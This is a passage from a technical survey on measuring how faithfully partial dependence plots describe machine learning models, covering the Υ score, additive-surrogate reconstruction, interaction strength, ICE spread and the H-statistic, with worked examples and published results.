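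That last figure is lower than it could be if the two features were independent. Under independence, their joint function includes both main effects and their interaction, so its score can't be lower than the sum of the two separate scores, which here is 0.922. The shortfall must come from dependence. Districts with larger homes tend to have fewer lower-status residents, so the two curves partly account for the same variation. This comparison requires only the three scores, but two features may still be dependent even if their joint score is at least as high as the sum.

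The scores are much lower in a credit scoring example. Szepannek and Lübke trained a random forest to predict default on the South German credit data, which cover 1,000 loans and 20 features. The best single feature, the status of the borrower's account, scores 0.221. The best numeric feature, the duration of the loan, scores only 0.077, although its curve looks reasonable, with risk rising up to about 45 months and then levelling off. In the scatterplot, the predictions spread over a far wider range than the PD values.

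The two features together score 0.304. Their joint plot shows that risk rises with duration whatever the account's status, and rises faster for accounts with a low or negative balance. The plot is useful for understanding the model, but it leaves about 70% of the variance in the predictions unaccounted for.

### Adding features one at a time

Szepannek uses forward selection to find a small set of features that accounts for most of a model's behaviour. The procedure first scores every feature alone and keeps the best. It then scores the joint PD function of that feature with each of the others, keeps the best pair, and continues adding features this way until the score is high enough or no features remain. Unlike ordinary variable selection, which looks for features that make a model more accurate, this procedure keeps the model fixed and looks for features that describe it.

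| Features in the set | Boston housing | South German credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.221 |
| 2 | 0.759 | 0.304 |
| 3 | 0.805 | 0.366 |
| 4 | 0.847 | 0.434 |
| 5 | 0.894 | 0.521 |
| 6 | 0.931 | 0.595 |
| 9 | 0.986 | 0.805 |
| 12 | 0.999 | 0.910 |

The scores in the lower rows are easy to misread. The Boston model's score of 0.931 is for a single function of six variables, which can't be plotted. It doesn't mean that six separate plots would convey 93% of the model, because the sum of six separate curves is a different function and needs its own score. A grid of two-feature plots shows more than single curves do, but it doesn't show interactions among three or more features.

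The procedure may not select features in the order of their individual scores. In the Boston model, distance to employment centres has the lowest individual score, −0.004, but the procedure picks it sixth, raising the joint score from 0.894 to 0.931. Apparently the forest uses distance mostly in combination with other features.

Forward selection can also miss the best set because it never removes a feature it has chosen. For example, if f = x1·x2 + 0.5·x3 with independent standard normal features, x1 and x2 each score 0 alone and x3 scores 0.2, so the procedure chooses x3 first. Adding either x1 or x2 leaves the score at 0.2. The procedure never scores the pair x1 and x2, which would have reached 0.8. Scoring all pairs at the start avoids this particular problem, but 20 features have 190 pairs. Full forward selection also takes a lot of computation, since it scores up to 210 sets for 20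 features, each with n² predictions.

When features are independent, adding one to a set never lowers Υ, because each larger set gives a finer conditional average. Szepannek and Lübke make this claim without requiring independence, but it isn't true in general. In the Boston example, adding distance to the empty set lowers Υ from 0 to −0.004.

### How Υ misleads

The following table gives exact population scores for several formulas with standard normal features. The PD curves are also exact, so estimation error does not cause any of the low scores.

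| Model | Correlation | Υ for x1 | Υ for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2·x1 + x2 + x1·x2 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 2·x1 + x2 + x1·x2 | 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.362 |
| 2·x1 + x2 + x1·x2 | −0.8 | 0.047 | −0.826 |
| 10·x1 + x2 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| x1 + x2 | 0.9 | 0.737 | 0.737 |
| x1 − x2 | 0.9 | −4 | −4 |

In the model 10·x1 + x2, raising x2 by 1 raises every prediction by 1, exactly as the curve for x2 shows. The curve scores only 0.01 because x1 causes nearly all the variation in the predictions. When the features are independent, a low score is never due to a flaw in the curve, since PD_j is then the conditional average and no other function of x_j could score higher. The curves for twenty independent features with equal, purely additive effects would each score 0.05.

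A low Υ can mean that the feature matters little, or that it matters a good deal in ways that the average hides. Szepannek and Lübke describe Υ as a measure of the variation hidden behind the curve, which is correct but doesn't distinguish these two cases. In the example model, PD1 misses a third of the variance. Half of that is the main effect of x2, which a curve for x1 isn't meant to show, and the other half is interaction, which does make PD1 wrong for individual cases. Separating the two requires comparing the shapes of the ICE curves.

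Dependence between features causes a worse problem. In the model x1 − x2, where each feature has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the features nearly cancel, and the variance of the predictions is only 1 + 1 − 2·0.9 = 0.2. The curve PD1 = x1 leaves −x2 unexplained, which has variance 1, so its score is 1 − 1/0.2 = −4. The curve for x2 has the same score. Both curves score far worse than no curve at all, even though their sum, x1 − x2, reproduces the model exactly.

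Changing the minus sign to a plus raises both scores to 0.737, although the curves are just as accurate. In the example model, the formula is fixed and the PD curves don't depend on ρ, but the score of PD1 still falls from 0.667 to 0.047 when the correlation goes from 0.8 to −0.8. The same curve of the same model can therefore have very different scores on two datasets.

Looking for a curve with a higher Υ would be a mistake, because when the features are dependent, the highest-scoring curve is the conditional average, which Friedman rejected. For x1 − x2, the conditional average is 0.1·x1, which scores 0.05. It is almost flat because cases with a high x1 usually have a high x2 as well. Anyone who used it to predict the effect of raising x1 alone by 1 would expect an increase of 0.1, but the model's output increases by 1.

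Szepannek and Lübke point out that Υ weights the curve by the data, so even when Υ is high, readers can misread the curve where there are few or no observations. If 1% of the rows lie in the right-hand tail of a feature, the curve there can be badly off without much effect on Υ.

### No accepted threshold

Szepannek wrote in 2019 that people still needed experience with the score to tell what level is sufficient, and no standard has emerged since. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues, 2020) recommends PD plots as part of an auditing procedure for banks and refers to Υ as a check on them, but sets no minimum value for it.

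Later work extends Υ to other kinds of explanation. In *Explanation Groves*, Szepannek uses it to score small sets of if-then rules that imitate a model, and leaves the user to decide whether a given value is enough. One example in the paper shows why a fixed threshold would be hard to defend. The model is a sine wave over one full period, and the explanation gives one positive value for the first half and one negative value for the second. The explanation scores 0.81, even though it misses every rise and fall within each half. It would be enough for a user who needs only the sign of the prediction, but useless for some other purposes.

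For single PD curves, a threshold makes even less sense, because the highest possible score depends on how much the feature matters. A cut-off of 0.5 would reject every curve of a model that draws evenly on three or more independent features. Reporting Υ along with the joint score of the features in question and some measure of their dependence is more informative. A score of 0.08 for loan duration then means that duration alone accounts for little of the model's predictions, which isn't a reason to discard the plot.

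### Numbers that describe the curve without testing it

Some other published numbers computed from PD curves are easy to mistake for measures of faithfulness. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy, 2018) measures a feature's importance by the standard deviation of its curve's values over the grid, because unimportant features tend to have flat curves. For a categorical feature, it uses the range of the values divided by four, a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

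This works reasonably well as a measure of importance. In a simulated linear model with coefficients 3 and −5, the two importances had a ratio of 1.65, close to the true 5/3. Greenwell and colleagues also trained a neural network on simulated data where only five of ten features matter. Their measure ranked those five highest, while two older measures based on the network's connection weights ranked some irrelevant features above relevant ones. They warn that outliers in a feature can inflate the standard deviation, and suggest using a more robust measure of spread.

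*Partial Dependence Variance*, a documentation page for the Python model-explanation library Alibi, notes that the measure captures only main effects. In the model x1·x2 with independent standard normal features, both curves are flat and both importances are zero, although the two features together determine every prediction.

For independent features, the importance measure is closely linked to Υ, which then equals the variance of the curve divided by the variance of the predictions. In the example model, the curves have standard deviations of 2 and 1 over the data. Squaring these and dividing by the prediction variance of 6 gives 0.667 and 0.167. (Over an evenly spaced grid from −3 to 3, the standard deviation of PD1 would be about 3.5, so the choice of grid matters here as well.) But the importance measure is computed without comparing the curve with any prediction. If a programming error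 turned PD1 upside down, into −2·x1, its variance would still be 4, but Υ would drop from 0.667 to −2. When features are dependent, the two measures no longer match even for correct curves. In the model x1 − x2 with a correlation of 0.9, each curve has five times the variance of the predictions it is supposed to describe.

Another metric, Explainability Ease, measures how simple the curve is. *Evaluating explainability for machine learning predictions using model-agnostic metrics* (Munoz, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the size of the curve's second derivative, taken over a set of points along the feature. The second derivative measures how quickly the slope changes, so a straight line gets 0 and a wiggly curve gets a large value.

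Their results use the opposite scale, on which 1 is best. For a dataset on Parkinson's disease, linear regression scores 1.000, gradient boosting 0.868 and a random forest 0.632. Holistic AI's software documentation, *Feature Permutation-Based Metric*, describes a calculation that could produce such a scale. The program divides each curve into three sections, finds the average slope in each, and compares neighbouring slopes by cosine similarity. It then combines the results for all features into a weighted average between 0 and 1. If the slopes are single numbers, as the description suggests, their cosine similarity depends only on whether they have the same sign. A curve that rises gently and then very steeply would therefore count as fully easy. This would fit the way Munoz and colleagues sort curves into easy, medium and difficult ones by how often they change direction. Anyone quoting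 an Explainability Ease score should therefore say which version it comes from.

Either version of the score measures how hard the curve is to read. Both curves of the example model are straight lines and would get the best possible mark, including PD2, which accounts for a sixth of the variance and slopes the wrong way for 16% of cases. The flat curves of x1·x2 also have no curvature, and they account for none of the variance. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the same idea as Partial Dependence Complexity, with a disclaimer that the organisation has not vetted the catalogue's metrics. Smoothing can make any curve simpler, and so easier to explain to a client or a regulator, but the smoothed curve may match the model less well.

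## Scoring all the curves together by rebuilding the model from them

Υ scores each curve separately, but someone looking at PD plots usually has one for every feature and can combine them. In the model x1 − x2 with a correlation of 0.9 between the features, each curve scores −4 on its own, yet the sum of the two reproduces every prediction exactly. Selbæk and Hammer therefore score all the curves together. They add the curves to make a predictor and measure how closely it reproduces the model on rows not used to estimate the curves.

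### Building the additive surrogate

1. Split the data. Selbæk and Hammer train the model and estimate the curves on 75% of the rows and keep the other 25% for scoring.
2. Estimate a PD curve for every feature. They use 25 quantile grid points and average over 300 training rows.
3. Centre each curve so that it averages zero over the training rows.
4. For each held-out row, read every centred curve at the row's own feature value, interpolating between grid points. Add up the readings, then add the model's average prediction on the training rows.
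5. Compute R² with these sums as the guesses and the model's predictions for the same held-out rows as the targets.

The predictor in step 4 is an additive surrogate. With c_j for the centred curve of feature j, its formula is

g(x) = average prediction + c_1(x_1) + … + c_p(x_p)

and the R² in step 5 is its reconstruction score.

Suppose the five example rows are the training data. The centred curves are 2.2·x1 and x2 − 0.2, and the average prediction is 0.85, so the surrogate is 0.65 + 2.2·x1 + x2. It scores 0.93 on the five rows. On a large held-out sample with ρ = 0 it would score only 0.76, while the exact curves, 2·x1 and x2, would score 0.83. Most of this gap comes from the constant, which should be 0 but is 0.65 because x1 and x2 happen to be strongly correlated in the five rows, which raises the average of x1·x2. The error in the slope lowers the score by less than 0.01.

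### Why the test fits nothing

Apart from the constant, nothing in the surrogate is adjusted to match the model. Selbæk and Hammer reject the alternative of feeding the curve readings into a flexible learner, such as a boosted tree ensemble, and reporting how well it predicts, because the learner could recover things that the curves don't contain. In the example model, the readings are 2·x1 and x2. Given these readings and enough training rows, a flexible learner could learn x1·x2 and score close to 1, although neither plot shows the interaction.

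They make the same objection to an earlier proposal by Danish Pruthi and colleagues, which measures an explanation by how much it helps to train a second model, the student. A more capable student benefits more from the same explanation, so changing the student could change which of two explanations ranks higher. Simply adding the curves requires no such choice, and it is roughly what a careful reader of the plots would do by hand.

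A milder change would let a regression choose one coefficient per curve. The resulting rise in the score, called the refitting gain, is informative about feature dependence, so it is reported separately.

### Main effects and interactions

To say what the surrogate misses, one needs a way of splitting a model into parts. Any model's output can be written as a constant, plus a function of each feature, plus a function of each pair of features, and so on:

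f(x) = f_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + … + f_12(x_1, x_2) + …

This is a functional decomposition. The textbook chapter *Functional Decomposition* treats it as a principle underlying many other interpretation methods.

Without a further rule, the split between main effects and interactions is arbitrary. The example model seems to have two main effects and an interaction when written as 2·x1 + x2 + x1·x2, but no main effects when written as (x1 + 1)·(x2 + 2) − 2. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two features that are each 0 or 1. The function AND is 1 only if both features are 1, and OR is 1 if at least one is. If all four combinations are equally likely, AND and OR have the same main effects (each feature adds 0.5) and their interactions differ only in sign, even though they look like different kinds of interaction.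 In both functions, the main effects account for two thirds of the variance. XOR, which is 1 when the two features differ, has no main effects, so its PD curves are flat.

The usual rule is that interactions contain only what main effects can't express. When the features are independent, this means that each component must average zero over each of its own features while the others stay fixed. The split is then unique and its components are uncorrelated. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) trace this result to Wassily Hoeffding's 1948 work. When the features are dependent, a weaker rule still gives a unique split, but the main effects can be correlated with each other and the components' variances no longer add up to the model's variance.

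The split also depends on where the data lie, as in Grömping's example, so the same model can score very differently on different populations. If both features of the example model had mean 3 instead of 0, but were still independent with variance 1, the main effects would have slopes 5 and 4 and the interaction would stay the same. The interaction would then account for only 1/42 of the variance instead of 1/6, and the PD curves would score 0.98.

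### The best additive summary when features are independent

Selbæk and Hammer prove that when the features are independent, no sum of single-feature functions approximates the model with a smaller expected squared error than the sum of its PD curves. They derive this from Hoeffding's decomposition, but a short direct argument also works. Let g be the surrogate built from the exact PD curves, and let r = f − g be what it misses.

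1. With independent features, the PD function is also the conditional average. The average of f among cases with X_j = x_j is therefore the average prediction plus c_j(x_j).
2. Among the same cases, g has the same average. The constant and c_j(x_j) are fixed, and every other centred curve still averages zero.
3. So r averages zero at every value of every single feature. It follows that r is uncorrelated with any function of one feature, and hence with any sum of such functions.
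4. Let a be any other additive function. Its error is f − a = r + (g − a). Since g − a is itself additive, r is uncorrelated with it, and the expected squares add up: E[(f − a)²] = E[r²] + E[(g − a)²]. The total is smallest when a equals g.

The remainder r is exactly the sum of the interactions. The R² of g against the model is called the additive share:

additive share = 1 − Var(r) / Var(f)

In the example model with ρ = 0, the additive share is 5/6, the sum of the two Υ values. Engineers who study computer simulations call these single-feature shares first-order sensitivity indices. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) estimates them from the variance of curves it identifies as PD curves.

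The theorem implies that, when the features are independent and the curves are well estimated, a low score comes from interactions in the model, not from a flaw in the PD method. A score of 0.6 then means that interactions account for the other 40% of the variance, which no set of one-feature plots could show. Selbæk and Hammer add that an additive model used in place of the original would miss the same 40%. The original model, however, can still use its interactions to predict.

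Step 1 fails when features are dependent. The curves may no longer be the best additive summary, and a low score may be due to dependence, interaction or both. But if the model has no interactions, each centred PD curve is that feature's own term, and the surrogate reproduces the model exactly, however correlated the features are.

That case is a good test of the software. A linear regression should score 1, and so should boosted trees with a single split each, because limiting trees to depth h rules out interactions among more than h features, as *midr* (2025) points out. Interpolating between 25 grid points smooths out the jumps of a tree model, so its score may be slightly below 1. A much lower score suggests a mistake in the code.

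### Interaction strength, an earlier version of the same number

The statistic is older than the theorem. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, add up a model's ALE curves and its average prediction, and define interaction strength (IAS) as the error of that sum relative to the error of the average prediction alone. With squared error,

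IAS = 1 − R²

where the targets are again the model's predictions. An IAS of 0.1 means that the summed curves reproduce 90% of the variance.

When the features are independent, ALE and PD curves coincide, so IAS is one minus the additive share. *Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models* (2025) shows that they also coincide for any model without interactions, even when the features are dependent. The two versions can therefore differ only when a model has interactions and its features are dependent, which is common in real data. Molnar and colleagues also compute IAS on the rows used for the curves, while Selbæk and Hammer use held-out rows.

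The published values give some idea of what to expect:

| Model | Bike rentals | Boston housing | Superconductors | Abalone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Decision tree | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Support vector machine | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Random forest | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The thirteen single-feature curves for the Boston forest together score 0.90. In Szepannek's forest for the same districts, the best single curve scored 0.512 and the best two-feature surface scored 0.759. The comparison is loose because the two forests differ in their features and settings, and one figure uses ALE curves. Still, a set of curves can evidently describe a model well even when each curve alone describes it poorly.

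On the abalone data, the support vector machine and the random forest predict equally well (both have a mean squared error of 4.6), but the forest has more than twice the interaction strength. Someone who needs plots that capture most of the model's behavior could pick the support vector machine without losing accuracy.

Choosing a model whose curves are more faithful can reduce accuracy. Molnar and colleagues searched for models of white wine quality, rated from 0 to 10, that combined low error with low complexity. The most accurate, an ensemble of boosted trees, had a mean absolute error of 0.41 and an IAS of 0.64, so its curves accounted for only about a third of the variation in its predictions. The most accurate model with an IAS of at most 0.2 had an error of 0.52.

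IAS combines all interactions into one number, whether they involve two features or ten, as its inventors acknowledge. The reconstruction score has the same limitation. The Python library scikit-explain calculates IAS from ALE curves. According to the library's documentation page, *Feature Interactions*, values near 0 indicate an additive model.

### Comparison with a fitted additive model

Another way to measure how additive a model is is to fit an additive model to its predictions. *Bayesian Additive Distribution Regression* (2026) does this with smooth spline curves and calls the resulting R² the summary-R². A low value indicates that interactions matter. The summary-R² should agree with the additive share if the features are independent, there is plenty of data, and the splines are flexible enough. If the fitted model clearly outscores the PD surrogate on held-out rows, that is evidence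 that the PD curves are badly estimated or that the features are dependent.

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) made this comparison for neural networks on five datasets in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, well before Selbæk and Hammer. They added up the PD curves, used the sum as a predictor, and compared it with additive models fitted to the network's output. On bicycle rentals the PD curves were nearly as good, with a typical error of 0.94 against 0.92 for fitted splines. On loan risk scores the error was 3.85 for the PD curves and 1.71 for the splines. They attributed the difference to PD curves that were much too smooth. Dependence between the features may have contributed, but the comparison can't separate the two causes. The errors are in the units of each network's output, so they can't be compared across datasets as R² can.

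A fitted approximation has errors of its own. Ferrere and colleagues approximate models with low-degree polynomials, adjusted for how the features are distributed. Using main effects alone, they reproduce 88% of the variance of a neural network for Californian house prices, and 91% and 94% for two models of census incomes. But they reproduce only 94% for a house-price network that is additive by design, where a perfect method would reach 100%. The approximation therefore loses about 6% of the variance in that case, so a shortfall of that size is weak evidence of interactions.

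### Does the score respond to the curves?

Selbæk and Hammer tested the score on 13 real datasets, with between 270 and 8,192 rows, and on 9 synthetic designs. For each they tuned four kinds of model: a random forest, gradient boosting, a neural network and a support vector machine. They repeated everything over 20 random splits into training and test rows. (They report 2,000 evaluation runs, although 22 datasets, four models and 20 splits make only 1,760.)

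The synthetic designs have 2,000 rows and eight normally distributed features. The signal behind the outcome is a weighted mix of an additive part and a part made only of products such as x1·x2. When the features are independent, the products contribute nothing to any PD curve, so the mixing weight determines the additive share of the signal. Five designs set this share between 1 and about 0.25. Three others keep the mix fixed and raise the correlation between features from 0.3 to 0.85, and the last has a numeric outcome instead of a yes-or-no one.

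On the real datasets, the PD curves had an average reconstruction score of 0.702. To check that this score reflected the content of the curves, Selbæk and Hammer damaged the curves in three ways and rescored them. They did not refit anything before rescoring, because refitting might have repaired some of the damage.

- They shuffled the heights of each curve among its grid points. This keeps the sizes of the effects but destroys the link between feature value and effect. The average score fell to −0.654.
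- They replaced each curve with random noise of the same amplitude, and the score was −0.617.
- They added noise in steps, from a tenth of each curve's own amplitude up to four times that amplitude. The score fell steadily and crossed zero between one and two amplitudes.

The example model shows why damaged curves get negative scores. The model's output has a variance of 6, and its intact curves have a total variance of 5. If shuffled curves keep that variance but have no relation to the model, the expected squared error is 6 + 5 = 11, and the score is 1 − 11/6, or about −0.83. Flat curves would score 0 because they add no variance of their own to the error.

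A similar calculation roughly predicts how much noise should bring the curves' score to 0. Noise with the same variance as the curves adds 5 to the squared error, which lowers the score from 5/6 to 0. Interpolation averages out about a third of the noise variance between grid points, so the score should reach 0 at a slightly higher noise level, about 1.2 amplitudes.

These controls rule out an important failure, a score that stays high whatever the curves look like. But they are easy to pass, and passing them doesn't explain why the average score is 0.702 rather than 1. Real features are dependent, so interaction, dependence and estimation error could all contribute to the gap.

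The 95% interval for the average, 0.695 to 0.709, covers only the variation between random splits, and Selbæk and Hammer say that the variation between datasets is much larger. They also left out one dataset, magic_telescope, because the PD curves of its support vector machine did so badly that this one case dominated every average. Tan and colleagues used what appears to be the same telescope data, and their PD curves reproduced a neural network with an error of 3.17, compared with 1.75 for fitted splines. A single model may therefore score far below 0.7 on the test.

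### Scoring against the real outcomes

The surrogate can also be scored against the actual outcomes. For the classification tasks, Selbæk and Hammer use the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They compare the surrogate with the original models and with two simple models fitted directly to the outcomes.

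| Predictor | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| The original models | 0.917 |
| Additive spline model fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Sum of PD curves | 0.890 |
| Linear model fitted to the outcomes | 0.883 |

They conclude that explanation curves capture nearly all the information that an additive predictor could use. That seems right for these tasks, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness. A linear model comes within 0.007 AUC of the PD curves, so straight lines could produce most of the ranking. AUC also ignores scale. If every curve of the example model were three times too steep, the surrogate would rank cases exactly as before, but its reconstruction score would drop from 0.83 to −2.5.

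A surrogate's score for predicting the outcome can differ from its score for reproducing the model. In the pneumonia data of Tan and colleagues, the PD curves predicted the outcome as well as the neural network did, with an AUC of 0.82 for both, but their error in reproducing the network's output was a third larger than that of the fitted splines. A surrogate can even predict the outcome better than an overfitted model because it leaves out part of what the model does.

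### Practical traps

An error in a curve's level hardly matters on one plot, but these errors add up when many curves are summed. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2023) defines main effects by subtracting the average prediction from each PD curve. In the example model with ρ = 0.5, adding these main effects to the average prediction gives a surrogate of 2·x1 + x2 − 0.5, which scores 0.73. Centring each curve so that it averages zero over the data gives 2·x1 + x2 + 0.5, which scores 0.85. The paper's decomposition is still exact because its interaction term makes up the difference, but its main effects shouldn't be added up without that term. A safe rule is to set the constant so that the surrogate and the model have the same average over the training rows.

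A binary feature's curve has only two points, so a straight line always fits it. Selbæk and Hammer excluded datasets in which more than 60% of the columns were binary, including a set of German credit data, because such columns can't reveal differences between kinds of curve. Someone checking one model's PD plots has no reason to exclude binary columns, and the score remains valid. But the shuffling control becomes unreliable, because shuffling the curve's two values leaves them in place half the time.

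**Probabilities or log-odds.** A classifier's output can be expressed as a probability p or as log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and the score can differ a lot between the two. For example, a logistic regression might have log-odds of −2 + 2·x1 + 2·x2, where x1 and x2 are independent and equally likely to be −1 or 1. It is additive on the log-odds scale, so it scores 1. On the probability scale its additive share is only 0.79, because the same step in log-odds changes the probability by different amounts depending on the starting probability. This difference also affects the study's synthetic classification designs. They fix the additive share of the log-odds, but Selbæk and Hammer explain the models' probabilities, so the scores shouldn't be expected to match the designed values.

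That is a reason to prefer log-odds, but they cause trouble with tree ensembles, which can output probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. The log-odds are then infinite, so the analyst has to cut the probabilities off at some small distance from 0 and 1. A cut-off of one in a million gives log-odds of about ±13.8, and one of 0.005 gives ±5.3. If many predictions are at the extremes, this arbitrary choice determines most of the variance. On one dataset where 60% of the predictions were exactly 0 or 1, Selbæk and Hammer measured an additive share of −2.11, which they attribute entirely to the cut-off. Setting the cut-off at 1/(2T) for an ensemble of T trees removed most of the damage. They recommend that anyone using log-odds report the share of predictions at the extremes.

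The surrogate uses only single-feature curves, so the score ignores two-feature plots, even one that clearly shows an important interaction. The theorem extends to surrogates that include a term for every pair of features, and such a surrogate would score 1 for the example model. But a model with many features has far more pairs than features, and most pairs would add almost nothing except estimation error. Choosing which pairs to keep would require the fitting that the test was meant to avoid, and Selbæk and Hammer leave this problem open.

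Forty curves might reproduce a model almost perfectly, but nobody can add up forty readings in their head. Molnar and colleagues report two measures alongside IAS that help here, the number of features the model uses and the average number of parameters needed to describe each curve with straight segments. Their support vector machine for superconductors uses 81 features and needs about 2.2 parameters per curve. Its curves reproduce 75% of the variance, but a reader would have to consult all 81 to achieve that.

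## Finding the interactions that averaging hides

The model x1·x2 has two flat PD curves when its features are independent and have mean zero, because the curve for x1 is x1·E[X2] = 0 and the same holds for x2. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) uses this model to show that a flat PD curve doesn't mean a feature is unused, although a feature that the model ignores always has a flat curve. ALE curves can also be flat for a feature the model uses, because positive and negative local effects can cancel when averaged.

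Simulations can make this problem look smaller than it is. Raskutti and colleagues generated data with 18 features, six of which affected the outcome only through three products such as 3·x1·x2. All 18 true PD curves are flat, but the variance of the estimated curves still identified the right six features at 500 rows. This is probably because the researchers computed the curves from the true formula. In 500 rows, the average of x2 typically differs from zero by about 0.045, which gives the curve for x1 a slope of about 0.13, while an unused feature has a slope of exactly 0. A fitted model usually gives unused features small accidental effects, which could easily hide this difference.

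### Measuring the spread of the ICE curves

ICE curves keep the information that averaging removes. In the model x1·x2, each row's ICE curve is a line through the origin with slope x2, so half of the lines rise and half fall. The ICE spread, calculated as follows, measures how much the curves differ.

1. Compute the ICE curve of every row over a grid of values for feature j.
2. Centre each ICE curve by subtracting its own average over the grid, and average the centred curves to get the centred PD curve.
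3. At each grid value, average the squared distances between the centred ICE curves and the centred PD curve.
4. Average these results over the grid.

In the running example, f = 2·x1 + x2 + x1·x2 with ρ = 0, the centred ICE curve for x1 is (2 + x2)·x1. The slopes have a standard deviation of 1 around the PD slope of 2, and are negative for the roughly 2.3% of rows with x2 below −2. Each curve differs from the PD curve by x1·x2, so the ICE spread is 1, compared with a PD variance of 4. For x2, the ICE spread is also 1, but the PD variance is 1 and 16% of the slopes are negative.

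The five example rows give a spread of 0.66 for x1 and a PD variance of 4.84. The spread comes out low partly because the PD curve is the average of the same five ICE curves. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n in step 3 corrects for this and gives 0.83.

Without step 2, the main effects of other features would count towards the spread. *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) proves that the spread of the centred curves depends only on interactions with the chosen feature. It also proves that correlation between that feature and the others doesn't change the spread, because every row's curve covers the whole grid, whatever the row's own value. The spread in the running example is therefore 1 for every ρ. However, some of the grid values may be unrealistic for a given row.

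The spread and the PD variance should come from the same grid, preferably a quantile grid. Plotting the results of step 3 before averaging them is also useful, because two curves with the same overall spread can differ in where the disagreement occurs.

### The H-statistic

A large ICE spread shows that something interacts with the feature but not what. Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic, from *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, can identify the partner. It compares the joint PD function of two features with the sum of their single curves:

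H²_jk = sum over rows of [PD_jk − PD_j − PD_k]² / sum over rows of PD_jk²

All three functions are centred, and each row contributes their values at its own x_j and x_k. If the two features don't interact, the joint function is the sum of the single ones and H² is 0. Another version compares one feature with all the rest together:

H²_j = sum over rows of [f − PD_j − PD_-j]² / sum over rows of f²

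Here f is centred too, and PD_-j is the joint PD function of every feature except j. Friedman and Popescu suggest computing this version first, to find which features interact with any others, and then computing the pairwise version for those features. They also define a version for three features, which separates a true three-way interaction from several pairwise ones.

The running example has only two features, so the joint PD function is the model itself and both versions agree. The variance of x1·x2 is 1 (the numerator) and the variance of the predictions is 6 (the denominator), so H² = 1/6, or H ≈ 0.41. Some publications and software report H², and others report H. With independent features, H²_j always equals the ICE spread of feature j divided by the variance of the predictions.

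*Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) points out that there is no agreed value at which H counts as large, and that no significance test works for every model, because the existing procedure requires retraining. In that procedure, Friedman and Popescu fit a model without interactions and add its residuals back to its predictions in random order, which gives artificial outcomes with no interactions. They then train the full model on these outcomes, compute H, and repeat. In a test with 5,000 rows and 100 features, 92 of them irrelevant, ten repetitions were enough to detect a three-way interaction and a separate pairwise one. They found no evidence of interactions for the features that had only additive effects.

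That test asks whether the interaction exists in the world, so someone who is checking a plot against one fixed model doesn't need it.

### When H misleads

The same product term can have very different values of H². The table gives exact population values for standard normal features.

| Model | Correlation | H² | ICE spread for x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2·x1 + x2 + x1·x2 | 0 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 10·x1 + x2 + x1·x2 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
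| 0.1·x1 + 0.1·x2 + x1·x2 | 0 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 2·x1 + x2 + x1·x2 | 0.8 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 2·x1 + x2 + x1·x2 | −0.8 | 0.48 | 1 |

H² depends on main effects by design, because it is a share of a total that includes them. This becomes a problem when someone uses H to rank interactions. Herbinger and colleagues simulated 1,000 rows with four features and fitted a linear model of the correct form, repeating this 30 times. At first x1 and x3 interacted equally strongly with x2, and H was similar for both pairs. When they cut the main effect of x1 to a tenth, its H with x2 rose although the interaction was the same. In another setting with small main effects, H was close to 1 for both interactions, although one was twice as strong as the other. A correlation of about 0.9 between x1 and x2 lowered H for that pair.

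The problem is worst for pairs of features that hardly matter. If their joint PD function has a variance of 0.0001 and half of that comes from accidental interaction, H² is 0.5. This may have happened when Greenwell and colleagues fitted a boosted tree model to simulated data with a real interaction between x1 and x2. The pairs x8 and x9, and x7 and x10, had the highest values of H, although none of these features affects the outcome. Their own index, which measures how much one feature's importance varies with the value of the other, ranked x1 and x2 first. But Herbinger and colleagues found that this index also depends on the main effects, in the opposite direction to H.

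Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021), in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, recommend dropping the denominator and taking the square root of the average numerator. The result is in the units of the prediction, and for the first three models in the table it is 1. Friedman and Popescu had already suggested a milder change, dividing by the variance of the whole model's predictions when only influential interactions are of interest. Either change stops irrelevant pairs from ranking highest.

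Neither change deals with correlated features. Iwasawa and Matsumori (2024), in *Interaction Decomposition of a Prediction Function*, give an example where the numerator is badly wrong. Their model is x1·x2·x3, where x1 and x2 are correlated with E[X1·X2] = 1, x3 is independent of both, and all three have mean zero. The PD curve for x3 is x3. The PD curve for x1 is flat, and so is the joint function of x1 and x3, because it is x1·x3 multiplied by the mean of X2, which is zero. The supposed interaction between x1 and x3 is therefore 0 − 0 − x3 = −x3, which depends only on x3. H² divides the variance of this term by the variance of the joint function, which is zero. This explains how H can exceed 1, although some descriptions of the statistic give 1 as its maximum.

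Iwasawa and Matsumori propose correcting the usual formula by subtracting the joint function's own averages over each of its two features from the joint function, instead of subtracting the two single PD curves. In their example, this gives 0 for the pair. When the features are independent, it gives the same answer as the usual formula.

### Splitting the data until the curves agree

*VINE* (2019) points out that an interaction score doesn't show where in a feature's range an interaction occurs or what shape it has. The VINE method groups ICE curves with similar slopes, then looks for a simple rule that describes each group. But the groups may not fit any simple rule, and in one test by Herbinger and colleagues, some groups still contained curves with clearly different shapes.

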